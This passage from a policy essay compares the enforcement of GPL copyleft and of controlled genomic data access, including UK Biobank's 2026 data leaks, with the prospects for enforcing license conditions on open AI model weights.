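If an American host dropped K3, its customers could switch to Moonshot's own service or to a host in another country, which might make it harder for American investigators to get records of misuse. Those services would not need American chips either. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that Alibaba's cloud unit had made K3 compatible with its own chips and that a platform using Huawei's chips could also run it.

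Moving has drawbacks that large businesses may not want to accept. A bank would hesitate to send customer data abroad to get around a rule at home. Cursor told two House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models. A small criminal group has fewer of these concerns, but it still needs a host that will accept it or enough hardware to run the model.

Hosts have much less control over image generators. A person with 20 photographs and a suitable graphics card can train a model of a classmate at home and use it without Civitai or a cloud account.

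## Enforced rules in copyleft software and controlled genomic data

Like model weights, free software and collections of genetic data are valuable files that people can copy without using them up, and people have enforced rules on both for years. Volunteers have made electronics companies hand over source code that a license required them to share. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million people, banned several hospitals in 2026 after its records appeared for sale online.

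### What the GPL asks for

The GPL, the copyleft license that covers Linux, lets anyone run a program for any purpose and change it privately. Its main requirement applies when someone passes the program on. A company that sells a router containing Linux must offer its customers the source code, including the company's own changes and the scripts for compiling and installing it.

The GPL regulates how software is shared but doesn't restrict what it is used for. A company could sell a camera for spying on journalists and comply fully by releasing the camera's code. The GPL's history is therefore useful evidence about model license terms that also regulate sharing, such as flow-down clauses and required notices, but poor evidence about bans on using a model for harassment or fraud.

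GPL enforcers have a stronger legal position than most model licensors, because copyright clearly protects code and *Jacobsen v. Katzer* lets owners treat open-source terms as copyright conditions. Under version 2 of the GPL, a company that breaks the terms loses its license automatically, and a court can then stop it from selling the product.

### From a purchase to a lawsuit

Anyone can buy a router or a media player and examine its software. Programs contain recognizable text, such as their names and error messages, so an investigator can often identify them without the source code. The investigator then asks the company for the code. If the company can't provide it, the breach is fairly clear, and the investigator hasn't had to read customers' messages or guess at anyone's motives.

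Users found many of the early GPL violations. Kühn, who has enforced the GPL for decades, recalls that system administrators were good at noticing GNU tar, an archiving program, inside commercial backup products. All but one of the violators complied. In 2003, dozens of people reported the WRT54G, a popular Linksys router.

A person who finds a breach usually still has to interest a copyright holder. According to the Free Software Foundation's *Violations of the GNU Licenses*, the foundation, which publishes the GPL, does not act on its own over programs it doesn't own. (The Conservancy's suit against Vizio is an attempt to let buyers enforce the license themselves.)

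Harald Welte, a German programmer, began enforcing the GPL around 2003 for netfilter/iptables, software that filters network traffic in Linux. He preferred to start with a lawyer's letter. In *netfilter/iptables reached settlement with Allnet GmbH*, Welte (2004) explained that an email reaches technical support staff, who probably already know about the GPL, whereas a legal letter gets the attention of the administrative staff. Other Linux developers later transferred rights to Welte's project, gpl-violations.org, so it could act when a product contained their code but none of his.

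The Software Freedom Conservancy is slower to involve the courts. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that the Conservancy spends "hundreds of hours" seeking compliance before it sues and tries not to drive companies away from GPL software. A company that releases code may still not have complied, because the code has to build into something that works on the device, and that can be difficult to check.

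In December 2009 the Conservancy sued 14 companies together, including Best Buy, Samsung and JVC. It settled with the defendants at different times, according to its page *Previous Copyleft Litigation*. Linux Today's *The GPL Wins Again* reports that 13 had settled or were in productive talks when the court ruled by default against the fourteenth, Westinghouse. Westinghouse's televisions contained BusyBox, a set of small Linux tools, but the company had not given users the source code.

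A case can still take years. In *Congratulations to Harald Welte on Another One* (2013), Kühn describes confirming a violation by Fantec, a maker of media players, in January 2009. About three years later, gpl-violations.org found Fantec still in breach, and resolving the case took another year. Welte reported that a Hamburg court ordered the company to pay a penalty and legal costs. Kühn thought this was fast compared with American courts.

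### A hundred wins and an unknown number of breaches

*About the gpl-violations.org project* reports that 100 cases had been finished by June 2006, all with legal success in or out of court. That is more than three a month since the project officially started in January 2004. Welte, in *Free Software License Compliance*, puts the eventual total in the hundreds, most of them resolved out of court. The Software Freedom Conservancy counts lawsuits against more than a dozen defendants and hundreds of actions without litigation over nearly 15 years.

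This is far more enforcement than anyone has documented for model licenses, but the figures come from the enforcers and cover only cases they chose to pursue, so they can't be used to estimate what share of violators was caught. Kühn (2021) doubted that heavily anonymized case statistics would give a clear picture, and said the Conservancy had decided instead to report the staff time and legal expense that go into enforcement. Corbet (2018) observed in *A GPL-enforcement update* that the GPL is enforced relatively little for a license that covers so much software.

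Compliance is also patchy. Jewitt and colleagues found in their audit that only 39 percent of the steps from model to application preserved copyleft. In 2018, almost 15 years after the first court cases over Linux devices, Welte wrote that the industry was still very far from solving the seemingly simple problem of compliance.

The work also depended on a few people. *The gpl-violations.org project* reports that the project was very active for a decade but has been dormant since 2014, and it refers visitors to the Conservancy. A guard who quit a Spanish *huerta* would leave an obvious gap at the canal, but GPL violators may not notice when a volunteer stops buying routers to check for compliance.

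### How version 3 forgives a first offense

Version 2 of the GPL has no procedure for getting a lost license back. A company that mistakenly violated the license of a program with thousands of authors could in theory need forgiveness from each of them. Version 3, published in 2007, added cure periods, which let violators regain the license if they fix the violation in time.

| What happens | Version 2 | Version 3 |
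|---|---|---|
| The company stops the breach, and no copyright holder complains within 60 days | No automatic restoration | License permanently restored |
| A copyright holder sends the company a first notice, and it fixes the breach within 30 days | No automatic restoration | License permanently restored |
| The same holder catches the company again and complains in time | No automatic restoration | No right to a 30-day cure, so the holder can end the license for good |

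Suppose a company stops shipping routers without source code on June 1. If no copyright holder has complained by the end of July, its license is safe. If Welte sends the company a notice before then, it can still keep its license by fixing everything within 30 days, but only if this is the first notice it has received from him.

In 2017, leading Linux developers adopted these terms for the kernel, which remains under version 2 of the GPL. A company that corrects a first violation within 30 days of notice regains its rights, according to Desde Linux's *Netfilter developers defended collective decision making*.

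Copyleft penalties are graduated only in that repeat offenders get less leniency. A violator either keeps the license or loses it, whereas the villages Ostrom studied could raise a fine slightly. The remedy does fit the violation, because customers can still use the source code when they receive it late.

### Patrick McHardy and the vote on enforcement

Patrick McHardy, a former chair of netfilter's core team, used the same legal tools to make money. He enforced his copyrights in Germany, where a company that receives a warning often signs a promise to stop and agrees to pay a penalty for any later breach. If he then found another violation, he could claim the penalty.

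The best-known figures come from Geniatech, an opponent of McHardy's that makes satellite television receivers. It claimed that he had brought more than 38 cases and received over €2 million, according to Slashdot's *Linux Developer McHardy Drops GPLv2 'Shake Down' Case*. That would be roughly €50,000 a case. In one case, he had asked for €1.8 million.

Some of McHardy's targets may have violated the licence. Welte (2018), in *Report from the Geniatech vs. McHardy GPL violation court hearing*, says McHardy bought a Geniatech product in July 2017 and found it in breach of the GPL. The head of Geniatech Europe admitted past failures out of court but objected that the injunction against the company was too broad. McHardy dropped the case.

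Other developers objected mainly to the secrecy and the money. In 2015 the Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation had published principles for community enforcement, partly because of McHardy. The text on the netfilter project's site forbids taking payment to ignore a violation or accept an incomplete fix. Ideally, a copyright holder refuses any money until the company has fixed the violation and committed in writing to comply in future. Enforcers must also verify a report before they accuse anyone.

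McHardy would not endorse the principles or discuss the allegations, and netfilter suspended him from its core team in July 2016. He kept his copyright, so he could still sue. Three current and former members of the team sued him in 2020. In January 2022, Kühn and Sandler added a note to *The Importance of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work* (2016) saying that the two sides had settled. Enforcement now requires a majority vote of the active core team. The netfilter project's *Settlement with Patrick McHardy* says the agreement is legally binding and also covers the Linux kernel.

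This is the clearest digital example of users holding a monitor accountable, as Ostrom's fourth principle recommends. It required a lawsuit and took more than five years from the suspension. Only a small group of developers can vote, which excludes companies that ship Linux and people who buy routers.

McHardy's defenders could say that large penalties work better than polite letters when violators are unlikely to be caught, and that the money would pay for more test purchases. Welte partly accepted this. In the passage quoted by LWN's *Welte*, he rejected a "too soft" approach and argued that if large sums were ever necessary, enforcers would have to collect them openly. Private deals are dangerous because an enforcer paid per breach has little reason to want compliance.

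This danger could grow when many people own rights in the same work. CMS's *Open Source Compliance* warns that litigation risk has increased in Germany as individual developers enforce licenses for their own benefit. A model licensed by a single company avoids that problem, but it has no co-owners who could outvote the company if it enforced the license abusively.

### Applying for genetic data

Controlled genomic databases restrict who can get the data and what they may do with it, so they resemble behavioral-use licenses more closely than the GPL does. The US National Institutes of Health runs one called dbGaP. A researcher submits a request describing a project, and an official at the researcher's institution signs it. A data access committee then checks whether the project fits the original participants' consent, which may cover only research on one disease. Approval lasts a year, renewal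 requires a progress report, and the agency can suspend access after a breach.

In 2025 the agency tightened its security requirements for users' computers. That April it also barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data.

UK Biobank has a similar process, described in its Oversight Committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026). An institution must have a record of health research and must not be in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background. The project must be health research in the public interest. The institution also signs a non-negotiable agreement, normally for three years, that forbids passing the data on.

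Each institution must then report every year on who has access and whether it is complying, or lose access. UK Biobank also compares publications with the approved project and checks that the registered researchers are among the authors. This is a rare working example of monitoring a rule about purpose, but it depends on researchers having to publish their results, so it would not reveal a use that somebody wanted to hide. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, an editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, recalls that in 2024 a team promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed claiming to have obtained the data.

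### Records on GitHub and on a resale site

The first leaks that UK Biobank found were mostly accidents. Journals often ask scientists to publish the code behind their results, and some scientists uploaded participants' records along with it. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants that it first detected this in 2022. The records carried no names or addresses, but the *BMJ* editorial reports that one file held millions of diagnoses and appointment dates for over 400,000 people. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a journalist used a volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation to match her to her hospital records. Collins replied that the volunteer had supplied this information herself.

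In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, Cynddl counted 110 takedown notices against 197 code repositories by 170 developers. If all 170 were among the more than 22,000 researchers who have used the data, they would be about 0.8 percent of that group. The true share is probably higher, because some researchers removed files when asked and never received a notice. UK Biobank vets its users, but the campaign group medConfidential argues in *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess* (2026) that each notice shows UK Biobank could not identify the researcher or get a reply.

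UK Biobank learned of the deliberate leaks on April 14, 2026, when an anonymous person, presumably a researcher in China, emailed to say that people were offering its data on Xianyu, a resale site owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found more than 160 listings that mentioned it. Most offered help with analysis or published statistics, but three appeared to offer individual participants' records, and one of those advertised all 500,000.

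UK Biobank traced these listings to approved projects by comparing the sellers' samples, two of which were only screenshots, with its own records. For two of the listings, the lead researcher said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. The third listing remains unexplained. The seller's screenshot matched data supplied to one Beijing hospital, but the dataset on offer had gone to a different project in Shanghai.

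| UK Biobank's published record | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects that received downloads, 2012 to mid-2024 | More than 4,000 |
| Institutions that had not confirmed deleting data after their agreements ended | About 700 |
| Xianyu listings that appeared to offer participants' records | 3 |
| Hospitals banned by June 2026 | 4 |
| Participants confirmed as withdrawing by May 22, 2026 | 158 |

Alibaba removed the listings. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but it had to rely heavily on what the hospitals told it and couldn't check every account. In Parliament, a member noted that the institutions had lost access and asked, "is that it?", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). A ban is a serious loss to a hospital that wants to do more research, but it matters less to a temporary employee who has already copied the file. The 700 missing confirmations are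 more worrying because they suggest that many institutions treated the last step of the agreement as optional, even if most had deleted the data.

At the government's request, UK Biobank also cut off all other researchers by closing its research platform on April 23. It emailed 28,582 researchers, some of whom then missed deadlines for theses and conferences. Because a leak can interrupt everyone's access, honest researchers have a strong reason to report a colleague who leaks data. Downloaders of open weights mostly lack this reason. But the tip came from a presumed researcher, and the closure that followed may make the next researcher hesitate to report a leak.

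### UK Biobank stops handing out copies

From 2012, UK Biobank sent approved researchers copies of the data and relied on the agreement to control their use. In 2024, before the sales, it required most projects to work on a platform it controls, where researchers could not download the raw records. They could still export their results, and no system checked whether a file labeled as results contained records. UK Biobank believes the people behind the listings altered the data and exported it as results.

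It now plans to inspect everything that leaves the platform. Doing this by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system for 2027. The Oversight Committee also noted that an AI model trained on the records might reproduce them, so exported weights could also carry participants' data.

The penalties have also become stricter. Collins (2026) announced in *UKB-RAP* that only researchers and institutions that had met all their obligations, including deleting old data, would regain access. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* requires researchers to register their public code accounts and check files before posting them. Automated tools search GitHub, Hugging Face and other sites daily, and violators risk permanent bans and legal proceedings.

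Collins had planned a gradual reopening from September. On October 22 he said an independent security company had approved the platform, but UK Biobank still needed permission from the government and the bodies that control national health data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源* (roughly, "Tracing the Xianyu health data leak," 2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a December 16 briefing on the staged reopening.

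Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude that checking applicants is not enough and that oversight has to continue after they get access. But UK Biobank already required annual reports, and they did not prevent the leaks. Its new plan depends much less on researchers' promises, because most researchers will no longer hold a copy of the data.

### Five features that weights mostly lack

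| Feature | GPL software | Controlled genomic data | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known users | Companies that sell products | Every registered researcher | Companies and hosts, but few private users |
| An institution that answers for them | The seller | The university or hospital that signed | The employer, if there is one |
| Visible breaches | A product without source code | Posted or advertised records, and papers outside the approved purpose | Missing terms and public products, but not private use |
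| Something to lose | The right to sell the product | Access for the whole institution | Updates and business deals, while the copy keeps working |
| Someone paid to enforce | A donor-supported nonprofit, besides volunteers | Permanent staff | Usually the licensor's own lawyers, if they choose to act |

Enforcing conditions on open weights is most like enforcing the GPL when the user is a company with a product. Moonshot AI can find a host that sells Kimi K3 as easily as Welte could buy a media player, and the host has sales to protect. A private user who harasses somebody has none of the five features. The GPL places no duty on someone who only runs a program, so enforcing it never involved such people.

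Private misuse of genomic data is also hard to detect. UK Biobank learned of the sales because the sellers had to advertise. If a researcher had quietly given the file to an insurance company, the annual reports and daily searches might not have revealed it.

### What a model developer could copy

A weights release could adopt most of the GPL's enforcement methods without becoming less open. A licensor could give first offenders 30 days to restore missing terms, as AI2's license already does, and publish rules on when it will sue and what payments it will accept. Several developers could also assign their rights to a nonprofit, as Linux programmers did with gpl-violations.org. This would suit a loose group like BigScience, where no one is clearly responsible for sending enforcement letters. The nonprofit would mainly help with missing notices and unpaid commercial use, and its threats would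 be less convincing than Welte's because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights.

A developer could also put a different marker in each recipient's copy to trace a leak, much as UK Biobank traced the Xianyu listings. This would end anonymous downloads, but approved users could still run and modify the model in private.

Requiring an institution's signature would exclude many more people, including hobbyists, small start-ups and students whose universities declined to sign. Recipients could not share fine-tuned versions publicly, so the license would no longer qualify as OpenRAIL, which allows redistribution. Reviewing every purpose would also take a large staff. A million users would require roughly 3,000 to 4,000 reviewers if a model needed as many per user as UK Biobank would need to check results by hand.

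These burdens could be reasonable for a model with a rare and severe danger and a few hundred qualified institutions. Even then, someone with a borrowed password could post the weights publicly, and banning the hospital or university would not undo the leak. A developer that followed UK Biobank's latest step would keep the weights on its own machines and let approved researchers study and fine-tune them there. It could then enforce rules about what the model is used for much more effectively, but the model would no longer have open weights.
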